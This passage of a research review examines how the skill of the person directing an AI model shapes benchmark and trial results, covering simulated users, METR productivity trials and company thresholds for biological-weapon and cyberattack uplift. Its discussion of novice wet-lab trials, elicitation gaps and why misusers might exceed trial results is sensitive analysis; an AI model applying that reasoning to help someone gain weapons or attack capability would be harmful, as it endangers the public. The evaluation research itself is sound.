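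Each participant used only one model, in one sitting, and both models date from 2024. Repeating the experiment with a current model would probably reveal less about people, for a reason that Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, set out. Suppose a person who cannot do the human part of a task pastes it into the AI and submits the reply, which passes with probability c. If F is the chance that a person can do the human part, then

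Pr(pass) = c + (1 − c) × F

Peh and colleagues call c the "AI floor". Exam designers use the same equation for multiple-choice tests, where c is the chance of guessing correctly. A high floor hides differences between people, because those without the skill usually pass too. For a person whose F is one half, a question with floor c provides (1 − c)/(1 + c) of the information it would provide with no floor. To be as precise as a test with no floor, a test therefore needs three times as many questions at a floor of 50% and 19 times as many at 90%. Current models can answer nearly all of ChatBench's questions, so almost anyone who pasted them in would get almost everything right. The browser games in *(Im)Paired Programming* probably had a high floor too.

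### Tests closer to delegation

Peh and colleagues propose estimating the floor before any candidate takes a test, by having the AI attempt each task repeatedly without skilled help. Five failures in a row show only that the floor is probably below 45%, and it takes 29 in a row to show that it is probably below 10%. Some tasks have a low floor for any model, such as those where the candidate has to stop an automated process, because someone who only copies the AI's replies never takes that step.

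They are using these principles to design a test. In trials of its grading, one of 155 attempts that simply copied the AI's output passed. This shows that copying rarely works, but not that people who pass are better at their jobs. The test also supplies every fact the work requires, so that knowledge of the job doesn't affect the score. It therefore measures skill at working with AI more directly, but leaves out the task knowledge that seemed to matter in the Claude Code data. Peh and colleagues cite a recent review that found no validated test of an individual's full set of skills for controlling agents, including setting permissions, recovering from errors and checking work independently.

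*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) reports the most developed experiment with several agents. In it, 249 people each led six teams of AI agents and six teams of humans. Each team had a leader and three followers, and GPT-4o played the AI followers. Every member received some of the clues to a puzzle, such as identifying the species of a strange fish, but nobody had enough to solve it alone. Followers could talk only to the leader, who questioned them and then judged how likely each of five answers was.

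Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, and leaders one standard deviation below solved 10%, averaged over the human and AI teams. After correction for measurement error, the correlation between skill at leading AI agents and skill at leading people was 0.81. It was still 0.69 when the researchers accounted for leaders' fluid intelligence, typing speed and skill at solving such puzzles alone. This suggests that much of the skill of leading these agents was not specific to AI. However, Imas and colleagues found that instructing a negotiating agent well differed from bargaining well in person.

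Good leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams, but did not write more words. They also scored higher on a separate test of recognising emotions in faces, which correlated with skill at leading AI agents at 0.37, or 0.24 after accounting for fluid intelligence. Because the test scores do not come from the leaders' messages, they avoid the circularity in the theory-of-mind ratings. The result is still only a correlation, and recognising an emotion in a face is quite different from judging what a language model knows.

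The puzzles test only part of delegation. The leader had to get facts from the AI followers, whereas a person who delegates usually has facts that the agent needs. The followers also produced no work for the leader to check. Someone could be very good at getting clues from the followers and still write vague requests or accept faulty code.

*CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs people with AI agents on tasks from the people's own occupations, which comes closer to ordinary work. The project's website, Collaborative Gym's *Enabling and Evaluating Human-Agent Collaboration*, describes a statistical rating system that ranks the agents and also provides evidence about people's skill. Peh and colleagues object that research tests of this kind do not screen out tasks the AI could complete alone, so some tasks may reveal little about the worker.

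None of these experiments follows the same people from one AI system to another. *Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* reports five studies that address this, including an analysis of 18 years of chess tournaments in which people played with computer help. A person's general score on tasks done with ChatGPT predicted how well they later did on new tasks with Google's Gemini or with a program for the board game renju. Different studies controlled for intelligence, social intelligence or knowledge about AI. This is the best evidence that the skill carries over between systems, but it doesn't show that skill with a chatbot or a game program predicts how well someone will manage an agent working alone.

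### Whether training improves the skill

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), which describes a randomised training study, treats collaborative skill as a set of habits that people can practise: writing precise requests, checking the output and refining the work over several exchanges. If the skill were a fixed trait, the only remedies for poor delegation would be to replace the person delegating or improve the product. The evidence so far suggests that people's requests are easier to improve than their checking.

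In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), middle-school students who attended a short workshop were less likely than a control group to accept underspecified prompts in a science task. They also asked more follow-up questions when a prompt was vague. The workshop group's final answers were only modestly better, and both groups scored poorly. Students in the control group did worse when they replaced a prompt that was already well specified, much like the ChatBench participants who rewrote the exam questions. Advising people to put every request in their own words could therefore do harm unless they also learn which details to keep.

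*Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) is a study of students using AI for data science. Demonstrations and extra time helped them write clearer prompts, but they still struggled to evaluate the output. Technical experience was the strongest predictor of success on their homework. A short course on prompting may be little help to someone who doesn't know what a correct analysis looks like.

People may get better at checking an AI's advice if they find out when it was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments in which an AI advised people. When people received both explanations and feedback on the correct answer, human-AI pairs tended to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. When people received explanations but no feedback, pairs tended to do worse than whichever of the two was better alone.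 The experiments differed in other ways, so feedback may not have caused the improvement.

Isolating the effect of training is difficult in workplace trials. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) compared two ways of teaching people to use Microsoft's Copilot, in an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. One group learned to treat AI as a "thought partner", and the other received standard instruction in Copilot's features. But the first group had also just practised a structured method for using AI in pairs, so any later difference between the groups could come from the practice or the training. The experiment also took place within a single day, which was too short to show whether either lesson had lasting effects.

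## What a capability score can claim

Evaluators need results long before anyone has a settled measure of how well people work with AI, so every test of an agent uses a stand-in for the principal. Whether a score supports a claim depends on that stand-in and on whose use of the model the claim describes.

### Best, average and worst cases

A capability claim can describe what a model does with the best available principal, what it does on average for a stated population, or what it does for its weakest users. In the first section's notation, with S averaged over tasks:

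Best case = highest S among the available principals

Average case = average of S over the principal population

Worst case = average of S over the users who do worst

The principal population is the range of people whose use of a system the evaluators want to describe. Suppose model A succeeds 80% of the time with skilled principals and 40% with unskilled ones, while model B succeeds 70% and 60% of the time. If s is the share of tasks that come from skilled principals, the average success rates in percent are

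A = 40 + 40s

B = 60 + 10s

| Claim | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 80% | 70% |
| Average, 30% skilled | 52% | 63% |
| Average, two thirds skilled | 67% | 67% |
| Average, 80% skilled | 72% | 68% |
| Worst case | 40% | 60% |

A benchmark with a skilled stand-in would put A ten points ahead of B. A company where three in ten employees were skilled would still do better with B until training raised that share above two thirds. The example assumes that skilled and unskilled employees bring the same tasks. If skilled employees take on harder work, as they often do, a company that only counted successes in its logs could find little difference between the two groups and conclude that skill doesn't matter.

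### Who stands in for the principal

| Stand-in | What the test fixes | What it misses | Likely error as an estimate of average use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's author | One description per task, with tests that match it | Omissions, replies and corrections | Too high if users leave out what they want, too low if they would have corrected the agent |
| A simulated user | The role and the model that plays it | Forgetting, impatience and differences between people | Usually too high |
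| An expert doing elicitation | A skilled team, its tools and a deadline | Ordinary users, and experts with more time | Too high, though too low for the best case |
| Recruited people | The task, the pay and the instructions | People and tasks that stay out of the study | Either way |

When the author is the principal, the two errors bias the score in opposite directions, so users may see better or worse performance than a SWE-bench score suggests. The ranking of models is also unreliable, since two models swapped places in RealSWE when the requests became more ordinary.

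Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. METR, a non-profit institute that tests AI models, does this before some releases. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model over ten business days and used five tasks to judge whether it would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. The principals there would be the company's own researchers, who would have months to learn what the model does well. A success in those ten days shows that the model can do at least that much, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because someone with more time or a better harness might have succeeded.

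The confusion and impatience of recruited participants are real, but researchers usually choose their goals. In the Oxford medical trial, for example, participants described a headache they did not have, and a person in pain might have given more or less detail.

### How a simulated customer works

The best-known test with a simulated user is τ-bench, which covers customer service for an airline and an online shop. In each of its 165 tasks, a language model plays the customer and follows a written instruction, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle under certain constraints. The agent has the company's policies and tools for reading and changing a database.

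After the two finish exchanging messages, a program compares the database with the only final state counted as correct and checks that the agent's messages contained any information the task required. The agent passes or fails, with no partial credit.

The simulated customer controls when the agent learns each fact, so its mistakes can change the result. In τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark, it can also act on the shared system. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated user separately, on whether it carries out its assigned role. The simulated user's most common failure hardly affects the agent's score, so a plausible score isn't evidence that the simulation ran as intended. Even a simulated user that follows its instructions perfectly could behave unlike any real customer.

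### Real people on the same tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured that second problem by recruiting 451 people to play the customer across all 165 tasks. They compared these conversations with ones in which one of 31 models simulated the customer, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching up to 77.8%.

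The simulated customers made the agent's work easier. They volunteered names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, whereas a person might write only that they needed help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers also rarely accused the agent of anything when it made a mistake.

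Four models trained specifically to imitate users produced lower success rates than people did. These models didn't resemble people more closely than the others did, so Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to difficulty in following a complicated role. Telling a model to act more like a person didn't reliably help. In a small test on 50 tasks, a prompt based on the study's findings made some habits more like people's but lowered the overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

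Some of the 14-point gap between people and the most helpful simulator may come from the participants. They were paid to play a role, and one who misread the instruction could cause the agent to fail. Real customers make mistakes too, but they know where they want to fly. Participants also considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had failed, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it had passed. Some of the gap may therefore come from outcomes that the check failed but a customer would have accepted.

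Simulated users can also make a score too low. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of the shop tasks, three at each level of success from 0% to 100%, based on GPT-4o's five attempts at each task with a simulated customer. People in the United States then tried the same tasks with the same agent. It succeeded with them 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Some improvement on the hardest tasks was likely anyway, because five failures in a row are partly bad luck, but luck in choosing the tasks doesn't easily explain the fall on the 60% tasks.

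These errors partly cancel. The simulated success rate averaged 50% across the six levels by design, and the rate with Americans was 45.2%. But the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The simulated average was therefore about right for the first group but almost 11 points too high for the second.

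A worst-case claim needs this kind of breakdown, which a single simulated customer can't provide. The result also shows why it is misleading to call the lowest-scoring users the "weakest users". Speakers of one dialect may have given equally complete instructions that the model understood less well.

Even the choice of model to play the customer affects the score. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so two laboratories could publish scores nine points apart for the same agent. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of the agents holds. There is reason to do the same in medicine, because the simulated patients in the Oxford trial did better than real people and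 failed on different cases.

### Simulated users built from recorded sessions

A simulator might behave more like a person if it imitated a particular one. Recordings of developers working with coding agents seem ideal for this, but evaluators can't just replay the developers' messages to a new agent. A developer's complaint that the old agent saved a change too early would make no sense if the new agent had waited.

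*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, November 2026) replaces the script with a model of what the developer wanted. Language models read the recording and list the developer's intents, which are the results or information the developer was after. Each intent has criteria for satisfying it, and may have conditions that led the developer to raise or drop it. For example, "write a test" might become relevant only once the new feature exists, and one criterion for "fix the bug" might be that the agent must not skip the failing test.

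After each of the new agent's turns, the simulator checks the work against these criteria and conditions and updates the state of every intent. It then writes the next message, matching the developer's style in features such as length and punctuation. The replay ends when the agent has satisfied every intent, the simulated developer has given up on those that remain, or several turns pass without change.

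The researchers tested SWE-WhatIf on 89 recorded sessions. A language model compared the simulated replies with the real ones and rated their similarity at 49.1 out of 100 on average. SWE-Together, an earlier method that decides when to send each of the recorded messages, scored 45.9. In a second test, the researchers told one agent to avoid the actions that the real developer had objected to and another to repeat them. The first agent should do better if the simulator is faithful. It won 66.3% of comparisons when SWE-WhatIf simulated the developer. With three other simulators, it won between 51% and 56%, and none of those results was significantly better than chance.

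SWE-WhatIf therefore responds better to what an agent does, but it is still an approximation. In about half of the replays, the simulated developer asked at least once for work that the real one never requested. Sixteen developers read replays of their own sessions and said that 49% of the simulated messages sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not.

The method also misses some of the ways developers fail to check an agent's work. It treats anything the real developer didn't object to as acceptable, so an error they missed in the recorded session can become one of the simulated developer's requirements. The simulated developer also reads every action the agent takes, while a real one may skim.

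Kim, Wu and Kim then used 58 of the sessions to compare five models. Their score multiplies the share of goals the agent met by (r + 1)/(m + 1), where r is the number of follow-up messages the real developer sent and m is the number the simulated developer needed. If an agent met 70% of the goals, and the simulated developer needed four messages where the real one had sent five, the agent would score 84. They also ranked the models separately for sessions that began with detailed requests and those that began with brief ones.

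| Model | Score, all sessions | Rank, all | Rank, detailed requests | Rank, brief requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 71.7 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Data from real sessions show the same reversal as the hypothetical example. A company whose developers write long specifications would choose GPT-6 Sol, and one whose developers write one-line requests would choose Claude Opus 5.5. When requests were detailed, all five models completed about the same amount of the work, but the GPT models took fewer messages. When requests were brief, the Claude models met more goals.

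The evidence is too weak to base a purchase on. Each model attempted each session only once, and the groups contain just 26 and 32 sessions. The groups also contain different tasks, so developers may have written detailed requests for the kind of work that suits the GPT models. Testing every task with both a detailed and a brief opening request would separate the effect of the request's detail from the effect of the task.

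### METR's trials with developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a well-known result about real principals. In this METR trial, 16 developers listed 246 tasks on projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards believed it had shortened it by 20%. The work actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

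The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the rest, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. This is evidence against the objection that the developers were not very good at using the tools, and that the trial therefore measured weak delegation more than weak models.

The main evidence for the skill explanation was a single developer with more than 50 hours of experience, who worked about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told the researchers they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. That developer had slowed down with AI, and including both developers moves the estimated effect on experienced users' speed to roughly zero. Two people are too few to confirm or rule out the skill explanation, and hardly anyone in the trial had the hundreds of hours of practice it may require. A speedup among experienced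 users would also be ambiguous, because people who rely on AI may become slower without it.

The developers' knowledge of their projects may matter more than their skill with Cursor. They slowed down more on familiar work, and said the AI lacked knowledge of the project that they found hard to put into words. One developer knew that a particular line of code had to stay because of an odd case, but the model didn't have that information. The developers failed to supply context, but perhaps not through carelessness, since writing down everything they had learned in five years could take longer than fixing the bug.

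The trial also measured uplift, which depends on how fast someone works alone. An expert may delegate better than a novice and still gain less, because the expert needed less help. The 19% figure is therefore an average-case result for people who know a large project very well and have moderate experience with AI. It is weak evidence about the best case in early 2025 and no evidence about novices.

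METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that work took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). The returning developers had more practice, so their larger estimated time saving fits the skill explanation, but there were only ten of them and the intervals overlap widely.

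By then, many of the best principals had opted out. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take them 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR (2026) considers the results a likely lower bound on the true speedup, and says it is probably missing data on the most active AI users.

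The same data give some idea of how much the effect varies. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. The 25% estimate is the highest of 57, with only about 14 tasks per developer, so it may be partly due to chance.

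A survey can reach the people who avoid such trials, but it has to rely on their own impressions. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. People who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains. They may have become more skilled, or they may use AI more because their work suits it. METR's own employees, who know how much the developers in the first trial misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains of any group.

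### Code written by AI

AI companies also publish the share of their code that a model writes. This share doesn't measure who decided what the code should do. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, users made most of the decisions about what to do, while the agent made most of the decisions about how to do it. A company can therefore truthfully say that AI writes nearly all its code even if its engineers still choose, specify and check most of the work. Those engineers are also among the most practised users, so the figure is closer to a best case than an average.

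Nor does a large share of the code imply an equally large gain in output. METR (2026) models a researcher who divides a fixed amount of time between coding and other work. If coding took a share b of the researcher's time before AI, and AI makes it g times as fast, total output rises by a factor of

U = [b × g^(e − 1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(e − 1))

where e measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Suppose coding took 40% of the time and is now ten times as fast. If the researcher needs code and other work in fixed proportions (e = 0), output rises by a factor of about 1.6. If extra code substitutes readily for other work (e = 2), it rises by a factor of 4.6. Nobody knows which value is right for AI research, so METR tests a range. The study described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) fits a lower value,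 since developers with AI tools wrote much more code but did not release as much new software.

### Whether better models make the principal matter less

On any fixed task, the principal should have less to contribute when the model is good enough. The stronger coding agents in *Ambig-SWE* found the right files on their own and asked useful questions about other missing details. A model that does this recovers some of what a careless principal leaves out. The SWE-WhatIf results show that current models differ in how well they handle brief requests, so developers have room to improve this ability.

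The evidence from requests alone is less encouraging. In RealSWE, the best of the seven models lost as much performance as any other when the requests had little detail, and the weakest lost the least. Seven models can't establish a trend, especially when they differ in other ways, but a model can get better at writing code without getting better at guessing unstated requirements. In ChatBench, the gap between two models narrowed once people used them, which also suggests that users may not get the full benefit of a better model.

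People also give better models harder tasks, which can keep the gap between skilled and unskilled principals from shrinking. If model A succeeds 80% of the time with skilled principals and 40% with unskilled ones, a new version that adds two units for everyone on the previous section's log-odds scale would raise these rates to 97% and 83%. The gap would shrink from 40 points to 14. If everyone then took on tasks two units harder, the rates would return to 80% and 40%. The principal's skill would therefore make less difference on a benchmark with fixed tasks, but just as much difference in actual use as before.

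People still have plenty of harder work to move on to. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Human Progress' *A significant increase in digital labor automation* reproduces results from a benchmark of whole freelance projects, in which human judges compare an agent's work with a paid professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, Fable 5 did so on 16.1%. Some of this fast progress came from better harnesses, but most such projects still need someone to notice what is wrong and say so.

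How far people's ambitions rise is less clear. Some developers in METR's second trial said they now attempted different kinds of task that AI was good at. Respondents to METR's survey may likewise have spent some of the time they saved on things that were easy but not very important, such as an interactive dashboard for their data. Such work is less demanding for the principal. Others now run several agents at once, which leaves them less attention for checking each one.

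Better models could also change the principals. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, study this possibility with a mathematical model. Let h be a person's skill at a task and q the AI's, both between 0 and 1, and let p be the share of the work the person delegates. Then

rate of change of h = h(1 − h) × [(1 − p)(1 − h) − D × p × h]

rate of change of p = k × p(1 − p) × [(1 − h)² − (1 − q)²]

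In the first equation, practice raises skill and delegation lets it decay, at a strength set by D. In the second, people delegate more when the AI makes smaller errors than they do, and k sets how quickly they adjust. Nearly everyone ends up either highly skilled and delegating nothing or unskilled and delegating everything. With a better AI, more starting points lead to the unskilled state, and performance can improve for a while on the way there.

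This theory concerns skill at doing the task and is not based on an experiment. In the model, the AI's results do not depend on who gives the instructions. But if people need some skill at the task to recognise a wrong answer, their checking would get worse as they delegated more.

An experiment could show whether the principal's influence is shrinking by giving people of known skill either an older or a newer model for the same work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with part of this design. METR randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Because everyone had an AI model, nobody had reason to decline for fear of working without one. A larger version could compare how widely results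 vary between people with each model, first on one fixed task and then on tasks the participants choose. If the spread narrowed only on the fixed task, the likely reason would be that people choose more ambitious tasks when they have the newer model.

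## Risk thresholds that depend on who is using the model

Benchmarks rarely state who is using the model, but some AI companies' safety frameworks do. These frameworks are the companies' own policies on severe risks. They define capability thresholds and the protections that should be in place once a model reaches each one. For biological and chemical weapons, the thresholds usually describe a person as well as a model. The person may be a novice whom the model helps to do something that used to take training, or an expert whom it helps to do more than they already could. Whether a model has crossed such a threshold depends on how much help that person could get from it.

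### Novices, experts and specialists

The wording in the table comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. In August, Constantin (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026) reported that a new version of OpenAI's framework was coming, but OpenAI still used the existing one to classify a model in September.

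| Company and threshold | Principal | Operative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" |
| OpenAI, High | A novice, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
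| OpenAI, Critical | An expert | "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" |
| Google, uplift level 1 | An actor with low to medium resources | "Provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" |

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, revised in May 2026, is the most explicit about the principal's resources and expertise. It describes a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and that without the model would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. A model can also reach OpenAI's Critical level by completing the whole process with suitable equipment and no human intervention, in which case the user's skill hardly matters.

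The frameworks also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI's baseline is what a novice could do with the tools of 2021, and Google's is what the actor could do without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best models of 2023. The same model can therefore provide more help by one company's definition than by another's.

None of the novice thresholds specifies how many novices the model must help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, objects that the High level could refer to 0.01% of novices or to all of them. If 10,000 people tried, that would be the difference between one success and 10,000. Google's threshold comes closer to an answer because it also requires "additional expected harm at severe scale", which depends on something like

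Extra successes = number who try × (average chance with the model − average chance without it)

The averages here cover the people who would actually try, and those people may have little in common with the volunteers in a trial.

The companies know that some users may get more out of a model than their own testers do. OpenAI aims its tests at "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors" and treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Google warns that outsiders may work much harder than its evaluators to draw out a capability. The difference between what evaluators get from a model and what its most effective users get is often called the elicitation gap. Novices usually get less from a model than evaluators do, so the same test result can underestimate what the most dangerous user could do with it and overestimate what an ordinary user could.

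### Two trials with novices

Two studies published in 2026 measured what novices could do with models from mid-2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used questions and computer-based tasks. It came mainly from Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using several models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with models or without. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

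Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert results. The experts could search the internet but had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this is weak evidence that a novice with AI matches an expert who has more time.

The overall figure of 4.16 is probably an estimate from a statistical model, because Zhang and colleagues elsewhere describe an increase of about four times as the most extreme result on any one benchmark. It would therefore be a mistake to expect a fourfold gain on a typical task. The figure also rests on written answers from only ten people.

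The models often did better alone than the novices did with them. Zhang and colleagues infer that the novices used the models poorly. Low effort may partly explain this, because most participants who answered the written questions were paid by the hour, with no reward for correct answers. Someone determined to get a result would presumably try harder.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of help carries over to physical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All participants first had four hours of training in using language models. They then worked without human guidance in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour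 sessions, on five tasks that modelled a workflow relevant to misuse. The main outcome was whether participants completed the workflow's three core tasks.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core workflow | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the task with the clearest difference | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
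| The same task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
| Success on a typical task of this kind, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row depends on nine people. Its interval is wide enough that access to models could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%. The last row's estimate combines far more of the data and suggests a modest benefit, but Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

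People with models also tended to get further before they stopped. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group got that far. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. An analysis of how far each person got estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped, depending on the task. A standard 95% interval would exclude no effect only if that probability exceeded 97.5%, so the evidence of faster progress is suggestive but not conclusive for any of the tasks.

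Together, the studies suggest that answering questions was not the main obstacle to completing the workflow. If completion had depended only on the kind of knowledge that Zhang and colleagues tested, a fourfold gain should have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to more than 20%, which is outside the interval that Hong and colleagues report. This comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differed in other ways.

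### From "novices failed" to "below the threshold"

Suppose a company repeats the laboratory trial with a new model, gets the same result and concludes that the model is below its threshold for helping novices. That conclusion relies on several assumptions:

- The trial could have detected an improvement large enough to matter.
- Novices would not get much more out of the model with practice.
- The people who would misuse the model are no more capable than the participants.
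- Nobody will build software that does the skilled prompting for them.

The trial by Hong and colleagues was the largest public one of its kind, but it was too small to reliably detect even a doubling of a low completion rate. If a model raised the rate from 5% to 10%, researchers would need roughly 340 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change, by the usual approximation, and this trial had about 77. When so few people finish, intermediate steps are more informative, but a company then has to judge how much completing an extra step helps someone who never finishes.

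The objection that people would get more from the models with practice is weaker than it first appears. The participants had up to 156 hours to learn, and those in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Heavier users were not clearly more successful on the one task where the researchers checked, although the estimate is imprecise (odds ratio 1.39, 95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). Earlier experience with language models made no clear difference either. Over the weeks, participants in the model group came to think the models less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that they would have helped. The developers in METR's first trial also showed no clear improvement with practice. However, this evidence covers only weeks of practice, and a misuser could take a year or learn from somebody who had already found out what works.

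The third assumption is the least safe because a trial estimates an average, but a single person could cause the harm. If one novice in 100 had the aptitude to succeed with a model's help, a group of 77 would have a 46% chance of including no such person. Even if it included one, that person's success would hardly change the average. In the laboratory trial, people with higher nonverbal reasoning scores were more likely to complete the task the researchers examined. The estimated advantage was about the same with models as without, but it was statistically significant only in the internet group.

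More capable people may also gain more from a model, since they know what to ask. In OpenAI's early study *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, access to a model raised the accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 points out of ten and that of students' answers by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. In ChatBench, by contrast, people who did poorly on their own gained most, but the questions left the best participants little room to improve. Experts have more to gain in open-ended research, where there is more room for improvement.

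Misusers may also work together. Anthropic's threshold covers "individuals or groups", while everyone in the trial worked alone. If four people each had an independent 5.2% chance of completing the workflow, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one succeeded, and they could do better by dividing up the tasks. However, the trial gave participants two advantages that many people with bad intentions lack: a fully equipped laboratory and a block of paid time.

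Software could make participants' prompting skill irrelevant. Once someone has written a harness, any number of novices can use it. *SymptomAI* showed in medicine that a well-designed chatbot can draw out much of the information its users would otherwise omit. Risk thresholds may therefore need to be based on the most skilled person willing to share a method, and a trial that gives novices an ordinary chat window doesn't test what they could do with that person's method.

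OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold already takes into account how little direction a model needs. A model can reach the Critical level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal", so the user has to specify almost nothing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that its Astra model was the first to reach this level. According to OpenAI, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step" if it has the right tools and access. Someone still has to supply those, so this doesn't show that any novice could do it. But for this kind of work, testing how novices prompt the model would reveal little about the danger.

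### Where physical skill sets the limit

The strongest reason to take the laboratory result at face value is that better instructions can't do the work of hands. Suppose success requires both knowing what to do and being able to carry it out:

Chance of success = chance of knowing × chance of carrying it out

If a novice has a 50% chance of knowing what to do and a 10% chance of doing it properly, the chance of success is 5%. A perfect model with a perfect user would raise the chance of knowing what to do to 100%, but the chance of success to only 10%. Improvements in prompting, software or the model's ability to answer questions could not raise it above 10%.

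Some of the trial's results fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch somebody do the work, as their most helpful resource, even though one group had several of the best models available. But on one task, the models often gave wrong information that the rest of the work depended on. Participants with models began that work sooner than the others but chose correctly about as often. Hong and colleagues describe this as difficulty in eliciting accurate answers, though a user can't elicit an answer the model doesn't have. A newer model would remove some of those mistakes even if the user's prompts were no better.

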